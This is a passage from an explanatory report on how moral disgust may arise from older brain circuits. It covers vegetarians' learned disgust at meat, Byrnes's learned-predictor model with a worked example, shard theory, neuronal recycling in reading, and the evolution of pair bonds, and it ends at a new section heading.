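Kelly's account still doesn't explain how anyone first came to feel disgust at a broken norm, a gap the reviewer of *Yuck!* pointed out. Vegetarians are a good group to study for an answer, because many of them grew up enjoying meat, later changed their minds, and now find it revolting. Their disgust must come from a change in them, since the meat is the same.

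The co-option account depends on the moral conviction coming before the disgust, so that an idea about right and wrong comes to trigger an old bodily reaction. If the disgust came first, vegetarians may just be people with an unusually strong defence against bad meat.

### Conviction and disgust

Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, call the process by which a preference becomes a moral value "moralization". Their clearest American example is smoking, which went from a personal habit to an offence against other people. To study this process in vegetarians, they advertised on the University of Pennsylvania campus and in a natural-food store. In 1987 they collected questionnaires from just over 100 people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it, excluding those who kept kosher.

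Respondents rated their agreement with 20 reasons for avoiding meat and marked which had been among their first. Thirty-six had started for moral or ecological reasons but not for their health, and 26 the reverse. The researchers combined answers to three questions into a disgust score: whether eating meat was "offensive, repulsive, or disgusting", whether the thought of it caused nausea, and how much people would like a favourite soup if a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen into it. The moral group averaged 9.9 out of a possible 13.5, and the health group averaged 6.9.

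People with more moral reasons also tended to have more health reasons, so the researchers separated the two statistically. Moral reasons still predicted dislike of the contaminated soup (a correlation of 0.51), but they no longer reliably predicted nausea (0.18). People reacted similarly to a murderer's laundered sweater. They treated it as tainted, but there was no evidence that it made them feel sick.

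Rozin and his colleagues predicted that moral vegetarians would like the taste, smell, texture and appearance of meat less than health vegetarians did, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The extra disgust in the moral group therefore looks like core disgust at what meat is, rather than distaste for its flavour.

The answers about timing suggest that the disgust usually came later. While 53 per cent of respondents agreed that they now avoided meat because it was disgusting, only 14 per cent said that this had been one of their first reasons. Rozin and colleagues also cite a 1989 book by Paul Amato and Sonia Partridge, in which 12 per cent of vegetarians gave dislike or repulsion as a cause of their change of diet. Nearly half had craved meat, and the cravings typically faded. But all these people were recalling the past, and someone who is proud of a principled decision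 may forget that disgust contributed to it.

The study is also small and old. Nuijten (2025), in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*, approved a plan to repeat it with a much larger sample before the new team had collected any data. While preparing the plan, the team found errors in the original calculations, and one result no longer held after recalculation. That result appears to be the finding that moral vegetarians reject a wider range of animal foods. The correction may itself rest on a misprint, because the standard deviation given for the moral group, 9.6, is impossibly large for scores that can range only from 9 to 27 and average 23.8. A value of 3.6 would restore the original result. The disgust scores don't depend on this figure.

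Some theories hold that moral beliefs grow out of emotional reactions, which would suggest that people who give up meat on principle are more easily disgusted in general. Fessler and colleagues (2003), in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, surveyed 945 adults and found that more easily disgusted people ate more meat. People who avoided meat for moral reasons were no more easily disgusted than those who avoided it for other reasons. The researchers concluded that moral beliefs cause vegetarians' disgust at meat, not the reverse.

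The survey makes it unlikely that moral vegetarians are just squeamish people, but it doesn't rule out disgust as a cause, because one bad experience can put a person of average squeamishness off meat. A vegetarian in an interview study described eating a bacon roll when the undercooked rind came away and dangled from the corner of the mouth: "And I—heaved, and put the cob down, and that was the end."

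In *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019), Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by following people as their views changed. In one study, students took a semester-long university course that covered the suffering of farm animals. In two others, participants watched a short series of upsetting videos. People were more likely to come to see meat as a moral issue if thinking about it aroused emotions such as disgust and guilt, or if they connected it with principles they already held, such as a belief that killing is wrong. So disgust can help produce the conviction that Fessler and colleagues regard as its cause.

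Both are probably right about part of the process. A slaughterhouse film shows viewers blood and also gives them an argument. The blood may make the argument more persuasive, and someone who accepts the argument will think of slaughter more often when looking at a steak. In either case, the thought of meat must become a trigger for disgust, and neither questionnaire explains how a thought can do that.

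### A concept without an address

Genes can build a brain that triggers gagging at a bitter taste, because the nerves from the tongue arrive at a predictable place. But people learn the concept of a slaughterhouse, and each brain may store it in a different set of neurons. Genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to the gag reflex, because nothing marks them in advance as the ones for slaughterhouses.

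This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols get connected to what they stand for. Steven Byrnes starts from this problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to know how people come to care about one another, in case someone builds an AI that learns as the brain does. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out more or less random and has to learn everything. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives that genes specify. The problem is how the Steering Subsystem can respond to concepts that exist only in the Learning Subsystem.

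For disgust, Byrnes separates three things that the English word runs together:

- The innate reaction is a set of partly involuntary muscle movements and the feelings that go with them. Byrnes suspects that there are two of these, with different facial expressions.
- The concept of disgust is part of what a person has learned about the world, and it varies between people and cultures.
- The triggers are the situations and beliefs that set off the reaction. People learn most of them, although some tastes and smells work without learning.

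This division removes some of the disagreement between Kelly and the constructionists. Speakers of Malayalam and English could have different concepts of disgust but the same innate reactions. It also makes the question about vegetarians more precise, because they need only a new trigger, not a new reaction or concept.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses baby geese to show how genes might attach a reaction to something whose appearance they can't specify. For a few hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow whatever roughly mother-like object it sees, even a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the brain responds to such objects and signals a learning circuit to learn the appearance of whatever is in view. The learning stops when the period ends. The genes specify only the crude detector and where its signal goes, and experience supplies the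 details. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether geese work this way.

### How the predictor works

Byrnes thinks the brain contains many such circuits, called learned predictors in this report, each of which learns to forecast one innate reaction. A learned predictor has three connections. The context is a large set of signals about what the person is seeing, thinking and planning. The output is the circuit's forecast of how strong the reaction should be. The supervisor is a signal that arrives a fraction of a second later and gives the correct answer. The difference between the supervisor and the output is the error, and the circuit adjusts itself to make the error smaller next time.

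The forecast can also cause the reaction. *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* describes a switch between what Byrnes calls "override mode" and "defer-to-predictor mode". In override mode, the brainstem has clear evidence of its own, such as a foul taste, and sets the strength of the reaction regardless of the forecast. Without such evidence, it defers to the predictor and passes the forecast on as an instruction, so a forecast of disgust produces disgust.

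His own example is digestion. The body should start making digestive enzymes before food arrives, so it relies on a forecast. An override raises production if food arrives and there are too few enzymes, and stops it if production has gone on for a long time without food. Over many meals, the forecasts settle at a level where the two kinds of correction balance.

The circuit learns mainly from overrides. In defer mode, the reaction is whatever the circuit predicted, so the supervisory signal matches the output and the error is zero. Even a badly wrong prediction goes uncorrected as long as the person's thoughts stay the same.

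A person has many thoughts and perceptions at once, so the circuit also needs a way to learn only from the relevant ones. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* considers someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the circuit linked the reaction to whatever was in mind, the person would become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that seeing the spider forces attention onto it and ends the daydream before the circuit learns anything. The brain may also set the circuit's learning rate to zero while someone is imagining or remembering. Blood in a slaughterhouse film would draw attention in the same way, so the viewer would link disgust to the carcass and to thoughts about killing and meat rather than to weekend plans.

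### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how this could turn an ordinary meat eater's thoughts into triggers. Suppose a woman watches three clips from a slaughterhouse. During each one, she has two relevant thoughts, "meat" and "slaughter", and the gore sets off her innate disgust reaction at full strength, which counts as 1. Each thought has a weight, which is how much disgust it predicts. Both weights start at 0, and the output is the sum of the weights of the thoughts she is having. After each clip, the weight of each active thought changes by a quarter of the error:

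change in weight = 0.25 × (supervisor − output)

| Clip | Output | Supervisor | Error | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

That evening someone serves her a steak. The thought of meat alone now produces an output of 0.4375, even though she sees no gore and isn't thinking about slaughter. Her brainstem receives no evidence against this, so it stays in defer mode and she feels disgust at a little under half strength. Because the supervisor is also 0.4375, the error is zero and the weight doesn't change, so the same thing can happen at every dinner for years.

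To lose the disgust, she needs an override in the other direction. Suppose she is very hungry, eats some of the steak, and the brainstem sets the disgust reaction to 0. The error is −0.4375, a quarter of that is about −0.11, and the weight for "meat" falls to about 0.33. Each further meal of this kind removes another quarter of the remaining weight, so it would take eight meals in total to bring it below 0.05. If she never eats meat, the weight is not corrected in this way.

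The disgust can also spread to things that never appeared alongside gore. When a person's thoughts change and there is no override, Byrnes's circuit uses its new prediction as the correct value for the moment before. Suppose the woman looks at a leather shoe, and the circuit at first predicts no disgust. A moment later the shoe makes her think of slaughter, and the prediction rises to 0.4375. The error for "leather" is then 0.4375, and the weight for "leather" rises from 0 to about 0.11.

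A chain of thoughts may therefore be enough to create mild disgust. This matters because Rozin and colleagues note that people can also moralize meat after reading a book about animal rights. But creating disgust this way requires the circuit to keep learning while a person is only thinking. If Byrnes is right that some predictors stop learning during imagination, those predictors could not learn disgust from thoughts alone.

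### Slow forgetting

Psychologists study learned disgust by repeatedly showing people a neutral picture followed by a disgusting one, until the neutral picture becomes unpleasant. They then show the neutral picture alone. People soon stop expecting the disgusting picture, but often still find the neutral one disgusting. Learned disgust usually fades more slowly than learned fear.

Defer mode offers a natural explanation for why the disgust persists. A person can know that nothing disgusting is coming and still feel disgust, because the knowledge isn't an override. The worked example suggests another reason. After one pleasant steak, the woman's weight for "meat" has fallen to 0.33, but her weight for "slaughter" is still 0.4375. If a later steak makes her think of slaughter, the newer forecast raises the weight for "meat" part of the way back.

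It is harder to explain why disgust lasts longer than fear, since the same circuit should handle both. Byrnes's account of a cure for fear of heights suggests a possible answer. As a schoolboy, the psychiatrist David Burns stood in terror at the top of a ladder for about 15 minutes until the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes thinks the brainstem eventually shut down a physically demanding state of alarm that was achieving nothing, and that this override retrained the predictor. He calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation". If he is right, mild disgust may last because it puts little strain on the body and so never sets off such an override. A vegetarian can be faintly revolted by the office barbecue every summer without her heart racing. The idea could be tested, since intense disgust should then fade faster than mild disgust when people can't escape its cause.

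### A month without meat

The predictor account explains less well what happens when people give up meat for a short time. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* followed 40 meat eaters who had signed up for Veganuary, a campaign to eat a vegan diet for January. Only 11 avoided meat completely. Before and after the month, the participants rated how disgusting they found pictures of ordinary cooked beef, pork and chicken. The more they cut down on meat, the more their disgust at it increased (a correlation of −0.44 between the change in meat eaten and the change in disgust).

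This is weak evidence that abstaining causes disgust. The study had no comparison group, and participants had chosen to give up meat and found it unusually disgusting to begin with. A word-sorting test intended to measure disgust indirectly showed no such relationship. The paper also describes an experiment in which people randomly assigned to take a meat-free pledge craved meat more than the others did. But the vegetarians who were disgusted by meat without especially disliking its taste suggest that craving and disgust can coexist.

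If the Veganuary result is real, the worked example doesn't explain it, because nothing during a month without meat would change the weight for "meat". The account can still explain an increase if the weight normally reflects a balance between enjoyable meals, which lower it, and things like raw chicken, gristle and the occasional documentary, which raise it. Someone who gives up meat loses the enjoyable meals but may see more documentaries. One participant mentioned a video in which a cut piece of meat contracted.

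The Veganuary paper favors a different explanation, in which humans evolved a default disgust at all meat and learn to suppress it for the kinds their culture eats. When they stop eating meat, they no longer need to suppress the disgust, and it returns. On this view, meat isn't a new trigger for a vegetarian's disgust. People who give up meat and see nothing unpleasant for a month should become more disgusted by it if they had been suppressing their disgust, but not if disgust depends on new bad experiences.

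The same paper cites a finding that is a more serious problem for a simple predictor. In conditioning experiments, pairing pictures of meat with disgusting pictures made people less willing to eat meat, but the same procedure did not work for plant foods. In the worked example, any thought can become a trigger, so the weight on "broccoli" would have grown just as fast as the weight on "meat". Byrnes could reply that genes make some connections easier to learn than others, as Garcia's experiments with rats suggest. But this reply makes the theory less useful for explaining moral disgust, because if disgust attaches easily to animal products and hardly at all to plant foods, there is little reason to expect it to attach easily to broken rules such as tax fraud.

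### Which parts are guesswork

Byrnes says he is very confident that innate detectors exist and that learned predictors extend their reach, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He calls his proposals for particular social instincts, such as compassion and spite, more speculative.

Much of the anatomy is conjecture. He places most of the predictors in small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens, but he hasn't tried to narrow this down. He thinks the supervisor signal passes through the edge of a region that produces dopamine, and he isn't sure whether it carries the right answer or only the error. He suggests that acetylcholine may control attention and perhaps the learning rate, but he doesn't know the details. The arithmetic of the worked example would be the same wherever the circuit was. But with the anatomy this uncertain,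 nobody can yet test the theory by observing a known "disgust predictor" while someone becomes a vegetarian.

### Shards

Two other AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, give a somewhat different answer to the same puzzle. They propose in shard theory that human values grow mainly out of reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to them. For example, a baby who tastes juice and enjoys the sugar becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is nearby. Pope and Turner call these tendencies "shards" and think a person's values are made up of many of them.

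Turner has also argued that human values are inaccessible to the genome. It is hard to find the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network, and for similar reasons genes could not attach fear directly to the concept of death inside a brain. Fear of death must therefore come from learning, together with simpler things that genes can specify, such as pain.

According to an online summary of the two theories, Byrnes thinks complex drives such as disgust are built into the brain, while Pope and Turner think people learn them. Byrnes replied that this was a misunderstanding. He more or less agrees that genes can specify only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions, and he offered his three-way division of disgust to show which part he considers innate.

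The two accounts still differ in emphasis when they describe the teaching signal. A reward indicates how well things went, whereas the signal from Byrnes's supervisor indicates which reaction was called for and how strong it should have been. Reinforcement easily explains why someone who hates slaughterhouse films learns to turn them off. It less easily explains why she would then feel disgust at a steak she can't avoid looking at, since feeling disgust brings her no reward. A predictor that learns from the disgust itself explains this more directly. Pope and Turner could add such predictors to their theory, and the two accounts would then be almost the same for vegetarians.

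### Finding letters without labels

Turner's argument and Byrnes's both assume that genes can't pick out a learned concept directly. Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, show that a designer can sometimes get around this, at least in a small artificial neural network. They begin with a beaver raised indoors that built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught. Something in the beaver's brain responded to things that could be piled up, with no advance information about what they would look like.

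The researchers posed this as a reading puzzle. They gave a network a long series of pictures of handwritten letters that spelled out text from Wikipedia, without telling it which letter each picture showed. They scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way so that the network could not use any knowledge of shapes. The network then had to respond whenever five pictures in a row spelled "fnord", a nonsense word from a series of novels. This resembles the problem genes face, because the designers knew which word should trigger a response but not how it would look to the network.

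Their solution was to build in knowledge of how letters follow one another in English. For example, after a *t*, the next letter is *h* about 14 per cent of the time. The network looks at a picture and gives a probability for each of the 26 letters. From these, a fixed table works out what the next letter is likely to be:

P(next letter is *y*) = Σₓ P(this letter is *x*) × P(*y* follows *x*)

The letter *h* follows *t* about 14 per cent of the time and hardly ever follows *q*, so if the network rates a picture as equally likely to be *t* or *q*, the chance that *h* comes next is about 0.5 × 0.14, or 7 per cent. The network then calculates letter probabilities from the next picture itself. Training makes the two sets of probabilities agree, and another part of the procedure prevents the network from giving the same answer for every picture. A network that confuses letters will keep making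 bad predictions, so it has to sort the pictures correctly to improve them.

The best networks distinguished "fnord" from other strings with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers replaced the letters with photographs, using apples for *a*, beds for *f* and so on, accuracy was 85 per cent. Using only the frequency of each letter gave 64 to 69 per cent accuracy on the handwritten letters, partly because *h* and *l* are almost equally common and so can't be told apart by frequency.

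The networks had some help that a brain might not get. A beaver has only one brain, but Pickett and colleagues trained 64 networks from different starting points and kept the best, because most got stuck on wrong solutions. They also told the detector what share of the test strings would be "fnord", and they took the table of letter pairs from the same source as the text. A similar table for 30,000 words would need almost a billion entries, so the researchers doubt the method would extend to whole sentences without changes.

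Still, the experiment shows that Turner's conclusion isn't inevitable. Genes might specify a concept by how it relates to other concepts, without specifying where the brain will store it. If they did this for disgust, people could have a built-in readiness to be disgusted by something as abstract as betrayal, which Byrnes's crude detectors could never recognise. Nobody has shown that genes contain anything like the table of letter pairs, and disgust at meat can be explained without it, since people can learn that disgust from gore.

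### From slaughter to fraud

For meat, Byrnes's account fills the gap the reviewer identified. The first person in a community to find meat disgusting can come to feel that way by seeing an animal killed and remembering that at dinner, without catching the feeling from anyone else. Each new vegetarian learns the disgust individually, using a reaction and a learning circuit that evolved for other purposes. Disgusted faces can then provide further teaching signals for people who have never seen a slaughterhouse.

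Fraud doesn't involve anything as physically disgusting as a slaughterhouse. If disgust at an embezzler begins in the same way as disgust at meat, people have to think of the fraud together with something that already disgusts them. Language could create this association, because people call embezzlers maggots, leeches and rats, and speak of dirty money. In the model, a listener who thinks of a fraudster and then of a maggot would learn a slight disgust at the fraudster, just as the woman did with the leather shoe. Such insults would then help create moral disgust as well as express it.

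This is only a possibility, and the broccoli result counts against it. An experiment could describe the same fraud to two groups, calling the culprit a maggot in one version and a monster in the other, and offer both groups his laundered sweater a week later. If the maggot group were no more reluctant to wear it than the monster group, talk alone probably isn't enough to make fraud disgusting, and the reviewer's question about how that disgust begins would remain unanswered.

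## Reading: how a learned skill takes over an older circuit

People have been writing for only a few thousand years, and for most of that time few of them could read. Evolution has had too little time to produce a brain circuit for reading, so readers must use circuits that evolved for something else. If learning can give a circuit a new use without genetic change, then learning alone could also have extended disgust to theft.

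Reading is also easier to study than disgust. Neuroscientists can scan adults who never learned to read, and children before and after their first lessons, but they can't find adults who grew up without norms.

### A place for letters

Skilled readers have a patch of cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds more strongly to writing than to other images. It lies on the underside of the brain, towards the back on the left. According to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, it is in roughly the same place in all good readers, whatever their writing system. One patient with epilepsy could no longer read normally after surgeons removed this area. *Small or absent visual word form area is a trait of dyslexia* (2025) links a small or missing area to difficulty with reading.

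In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explained this consistency with the neuronal recycling hypothesis. They argued that a cultural invention such as reading has to fit into a "neuronal niche". *A cultural side effect* quotes their description of this niche as existing circuits "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to take on the invention. The circuits for recognising objects are a good candidate because they already identify a cup from different angles and distances, and a reader has to identify a letter in different sizes and fonts.

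If Dehaene and Cohen are right, the older function should limit what people can easily learn. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson describes evidence for this in *Neural reuse* (2010). Across the world's writing systems, letters average about three strokes, and their lines meet in the same ways (in a T or a Y, for example) with similar frequency. Mark Changizi and his colleagues, who found these regularities, argue that cultures favoured shapes that people also see in natural scenes. The brain's visual biases should also exist in other primates, and *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* identifies a possible precursor of letter recognition in monkeys with no training on letters.

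Sometimes the older function interferes with reading. People naturally treat mirror images as the same object, which works for cups but not for *b* and *d*. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* suggests that learning to read may change only the visual habits that conflict with it, such as this one.

Visual biases probably don't fully explain the word area's location. Hannagan (2015) notes that its position is consistent even across senses, so its connections may matter too. *Intact reading ability despite lacking a canonical visual word form area* (Li, Kean and colleagues, 2023) describes a person born without the left superior temporal lobe, which normally helps to process language. This person reads well but has no word area in the usual place, as would be expected if connections to language regions normally determine where it develops.

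### Do faces lose ground to words?

Dehaene and Cohen also predicted that if reading takes over cortex that would otherwise recognise faces or objects, the response to those things should shrink.

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, tested this with 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Including the late readers let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Participants lay in a scanner and watched for a star among pictures of faces, houses, tools, checkerboards and strings of letters.

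The better people could read, the more strongly the word area responded to letters. Reading ability accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in this response between people. People who learned to read as adults showed the increase too, so it doesn't depend on learning in childhood.

The evidence for competition was weaker. The word area responded less to faces in schooled readers than in illiterate people from similar social backgrounds (*p* = 0.003), but this comparison involved only 21 people. Across all 63, the decline with reading ability was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The loss appeared only in the cortex surrounding the places that responded most strongly to faces. Reading seems to have limited the spread of the face area without damaging its centre.

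This loss was also greater in people who learned to read at school than in those who learned as adults. Children's visual cortex may be easier to reorganise. But the late readers were only moderately fluent, and more practice might have produced the same loss in them.

*Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) found no such loss in a larger study. The researchers scanned more than 90 adults in northern India, ranging from people who could not read to highly skilled readers. Literacy strengthened responses in early visual areas and made the brain's responses to text and faces more alike, but it did not reduce the extent of the response to other images. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, the areas for faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers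 and had not moved. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, describes the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours and still responsive to other things.

The Indian result makes a large loss unlikely, but a small one at the edges of the face area would be easy to miss. Comparisons between literate and illiterate adults are also commonly weakened by differences between the groups other than reading. Dehaene and colleagues found that some apparent effects of literacy on responses to faces and houses were instead related to whether people were from the city or the country.

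Studying the same children over time avoids this problem. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that these children's response to words developed in cortex that had previously preferred tools. In another study, the response to words developed in cortex that had preferred limbs. So words may compete with something other than faces.

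In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 48 American preschoolers to 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, either in letters and their sounds or in spoken language. Before and after the lessons, they recorded the magnetic fields produced by the children's brains as the children looked at words, faces and cars. Among children who had learned letters, changes in the response to words were positively correlated with changes in the response to faces (*r* = 0.48). The correlation should have been negative if the response to words had grown at the expense of the response to faces.

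That correlation may just mean that some children were more alert in the second session. After two weeks of lessons, the word area also didn't respond more to words than to other images, so competition could still develop over years of reading. The clearest change in the response to words was a drop among the children who had studied spoken language, which none of the theories predicted.

It is also unclear whether readers lose any ability. Yeatman and colleagues say no behavioural evidence shows that literacy harms other kinds of visual perception, but *A cultural side effect* reports that it interferes with judging the identity of familiar objects. Later learning may not displace earlier learning. Situational Intelligence's *Learning to read a second language establishes a parallel L2 representation* (2026) describes a brain-imaging study in which a second language's script occupied the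 word area alongside the first language's script.

Competition is therefore the least secure part of the recycling hypothesis. The hypothesis could still hold with little competition, since Dehaene and Cohen never required the old function to disappear, but "recycling" would be a misleading name if reading only uses spare capacity.

### Circuits with many uses

Anderson's own theory doesn't predict that a new use will displace an old one. His "massive redeployment" hypothesis starts from the idea that combining existing circuits in new ways is often easier for evolution than building new ones. A circuit performs a basic operation, which he calls its "working", and many different tasks can use that operation.

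To test this, Anderson collected 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on 11 kinds of task, including vision, emotion, language, reasoning and movement. Each experiment compared a task with a control task, to remove activity common to both. He divided the cortex into 998 small regions and counted how many kinds of task activated each. Of the 968 regions active in at least one experiment, 92 per cent were active in two or more kinds of task, and the average region was active in 4.3. When he used 66 larger regions instead, the average was nine out of 11.

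If the same regions are active in so many tasks, the differences between tasks must come largely from how the regions work together. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked at which regions tended to be active together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks for different kinds of task overlapped by an average of 0.60 in their regions but only 0.09 in the connections between them. Random networks of the same size would have scored 0.50 and 0.14, so different tasks shared more regions than chance would predict but fewer connections.

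Magnetic stimulation gives better evidence that two tasks need the same circuit than a brain scan, which can show only that their activity overlaps. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the left parietal lobe, people became worse both at comparing numbers and at sensing which finger was which. Comparing numbers apparently depends on something that finger awareness also uses.

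Yeatman and colleagues mention another limitation of imaging in discussing their own results. Non-invasive recordings combine the activity of very many neurons, so a region that seems to have two uses may contain separate groups of cells for each. Anderson also admits that his theory has no detailed model of how one circuit could serve such different purposes. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary published with his paper, suggests that the known cases may be a fortunate coincidence of separate phenomena instead of a general principle.

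### What the theories predict about disgust

Recycling happens within a person's lifetime, through learning. Anderson's redeployment happens over evolutionary time, though he and Penner-Wilger acknowledge that their imaging data can't separate evolution from development. Exaptation, the use of a trait for something it did not evolve to do, is broader. It concerns a trait's history and its effect on survival and reproduction, and the trait doesn't have to be a brain circuit or keep its old function.

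Dehaene and Cohen developed their hypothesis to explain skills such as reading and arithmetic, so applying it to moral disgust is an extrapolation, as are the other predictions in the table.

| | Recycling | Redeployment | Exaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the new use arises | During one person's life | Over evolutionary time | Over generations |
| Old function | Continues, but may lose ground | Usually continues | May continue or stop |
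| Where moral disgust should be in the brain | In a similar place in everyone, within circuits that already detect disgusting things | In many regions used for core disgust and other tasks, working in different combinations | No specific prediction |
| What should constrain it | Wrongs that resemble sources of infection should be easiest to learn | The shared circuits must do something useful for moral judgment | It may keep features that only make sense for the old function |
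| Competition with core disgust | Some loss, especially after learning in childhood | No lasting loss, but interference when two tasks need the same circuit at once | A compromise if selection favours different designs for the two uses |

Evidence about where activity occurs in the brain doesn't yet distinguish between these theories. The brain pattern that Gan and colleagues trained on disgusting pictures also responded to bad tastes and unfair offers, which is consistent with all the theories. Anderson's survey gives another reason not to treat insula activity as a sign of disgust. If a typical large region takes part in nine of 11 kinds of task, it is hardly surprising that the insula takes part in two unpleasant ones.

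Gan's pattern shows how active each region is, but not which regions work together. Redeployment predicts that core and moral disgust will use similar regions in different combinations, so testing it would require comparing those combinations. Testing recycling would require scanning people from several cultures to see whether the response to moral disgust appears in the same place in each, as the response to words does.

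The predictions about constraints have more support. Disgust is easier to attach to meat than to plant foods, and purity violations produce a disgusted face more reliably than unfairness does. The recycling hypothesis would predict both results if disgust extends most easily to things that resemble its original targets. Anderson points out that, on this hypothesis, a new skill should be harder to learn the further it is from what the circuit already does. Disgust at tax fraud should then be harder to teach than disgust at spitting.

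Manners, like writing, may have changed to fit the brain, so the brain itself didn't have to change much. If Changizi is right, people kept letter shapes that suited their eyes. Nichols thinks they also kept rules of etiquette that suited their disgust. These constraints don't rule out exaptation, though, because an evolved link between disgust and norms could have the same limits.

Evidence is mixed on whether newer forms of disgust keep leftover features of the original, as exaptation predicts. Nausea at the thought of sex with a sibling looks like such a leftover, but there is no good evidence that theft causes nausea. Even if there were, disgust could have been extended to theft through learning and brought nausea with it, so the nausea would show what the response came from but not how it came to apply to theft.

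People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral offences more harshly, which is the opposite of what a trade-off between the two would produce. But this link may exist because some people react strongly in general, and that tendency could also hide a small loss from competition.

A fairer test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could randomly assign meat eaters to watch films about slaughterhouses or equally upsetting films about car accidents, and measure their disgust at things unrelated to meat, such as mould, before and after. Recycling predicts that those who come to find meat disgusting will react a little less to mould, though in adults the drop might be too small to detect. Redeployment predicts no lasting change, but it does predict that people will judge a fraud more slowly or less accurately while dealing with a disgusting smell, if both tasks need the same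 circuit. Most experiments with smells have looked for harsher judgments instead.

### A new way into an old system

Faces and words could plausibly compete for space in the cortex because both need areas that can distinguish between thousands of similar shapes. Disgust may not involve this kind of competition. Someone who starts to feel sick at the sight of steak can reuse the gag reflex she already has. In Byrnes's terms, she needs a learned predictor to connect the thought of meat to that reaction.

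Reading also involves a change of this kind. Dehaene and colleagues found that in people who could read, written sentences activated almost all of the left hemisphere's network for spoken language. In the frontal part, the response to written sentences was as strong as the response to spoken ones. The illiterate participants already had this network, since they understood speech, and learning to read allows writing to activate it too.

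Speech processing does not seem to have suffered as a result. One region that processes the sounds of speech responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate ones. Some other regions responded less, but Dehaene and colleagues think this was probably because literate people found the sentences easier to understand.

This is a closer parallel to the co-option of disgust than the word area is, and it sets a high standard. If theft engaged disgust as fully as writing engages language, it would produce nausea and a sense of contamination as well as a wrinkled nose. Unfair offers and thefts have not met that standard so far. Moral vegetarians' response to meat comes closer, because they tend to treat it as contaminating, but the evidence that their moral reasons also produce nausea is weak.

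## Rejection, pair bonds and shame: other drives put to new uses

Researchers also explain emotions other than disgust as old drives with new uses. Some think that the bond between mates evolved from mothers' attachment to their young, the hurt of rejection from physical pain, and shame from the cringing of low-ranking animals. For each claim, researchers have to explain what the drive was originally for, how it acquired its new use and which of its original features it kept. The evidence is strongest for pair bonds and weakest for shame.

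### Mothers and mates

Most mammals part after mating, and the mother raises the young alone. In about 5 per cent of species, including prairie voles and common marmosets, the pair stays together. Numan and Young (2016) propose in *Neural mechanisms of mother-infant bonding and pair bonding* that natural selection produced this bond by modifying the brain system that attaches mothers to their infants.

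Numan (2016), in *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, models how the older system works. A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups. Late in pregnancy, hormones prime part of her hypothalamus, the medial preoptic area, to respond to pups. This area inhibits the circuits that make her avoid them and triggers the release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The accumbens normally inhibits a neighbouring region, the ventral pallidum, which drives approach. Dopamine and the hormone oxytocin together quieten the accumbens, so signals about the pups can pass from the amygdala to the pallidum and attract her to them. Numan thinks this also strengthens the connections from the amygdala to the pallidum, which would explain why a mother stays attached to her young after the hormones of birth have gone.

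In prairie voles, mating also increases dopamine activity in the accumbens. Numan and Young think dopamine and oxytocin then strengthen the same connections, but for signals from a mate. If so, the lasting attraction carried over from maternal care to pair bonding, and mating replaced birth as the trigger. The medial preoptic area may not have carried over. It is essential for maternal care, but its role in pair bonding is unknown.

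Pair bonds are also selective, whereas a mother rat will care for any pup. But a ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and rejects others, so some maternal systems already had the selectivity that a pair bond needs.

All mammals have mother-infant bonds and few have pair bonds, so the maternal bond almost certainly came first. Comparing closely related species suggests how pair bonds evolved. According to The Transmitter's *Mind blowing study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*, monogamous prairie and pine voles have more oxytocin binding in areas such as the accumbens than promiscuous meadow and montane voles do. Prairie voles bonded more readily when researchers increased the number of receptors there, and less readily when researchers blocked them. A genetic change in the location of oxytocin receptors in the brain therefore looked like a good candidate for how maternal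 bonding was extended to mates.

### Voles without the receptor

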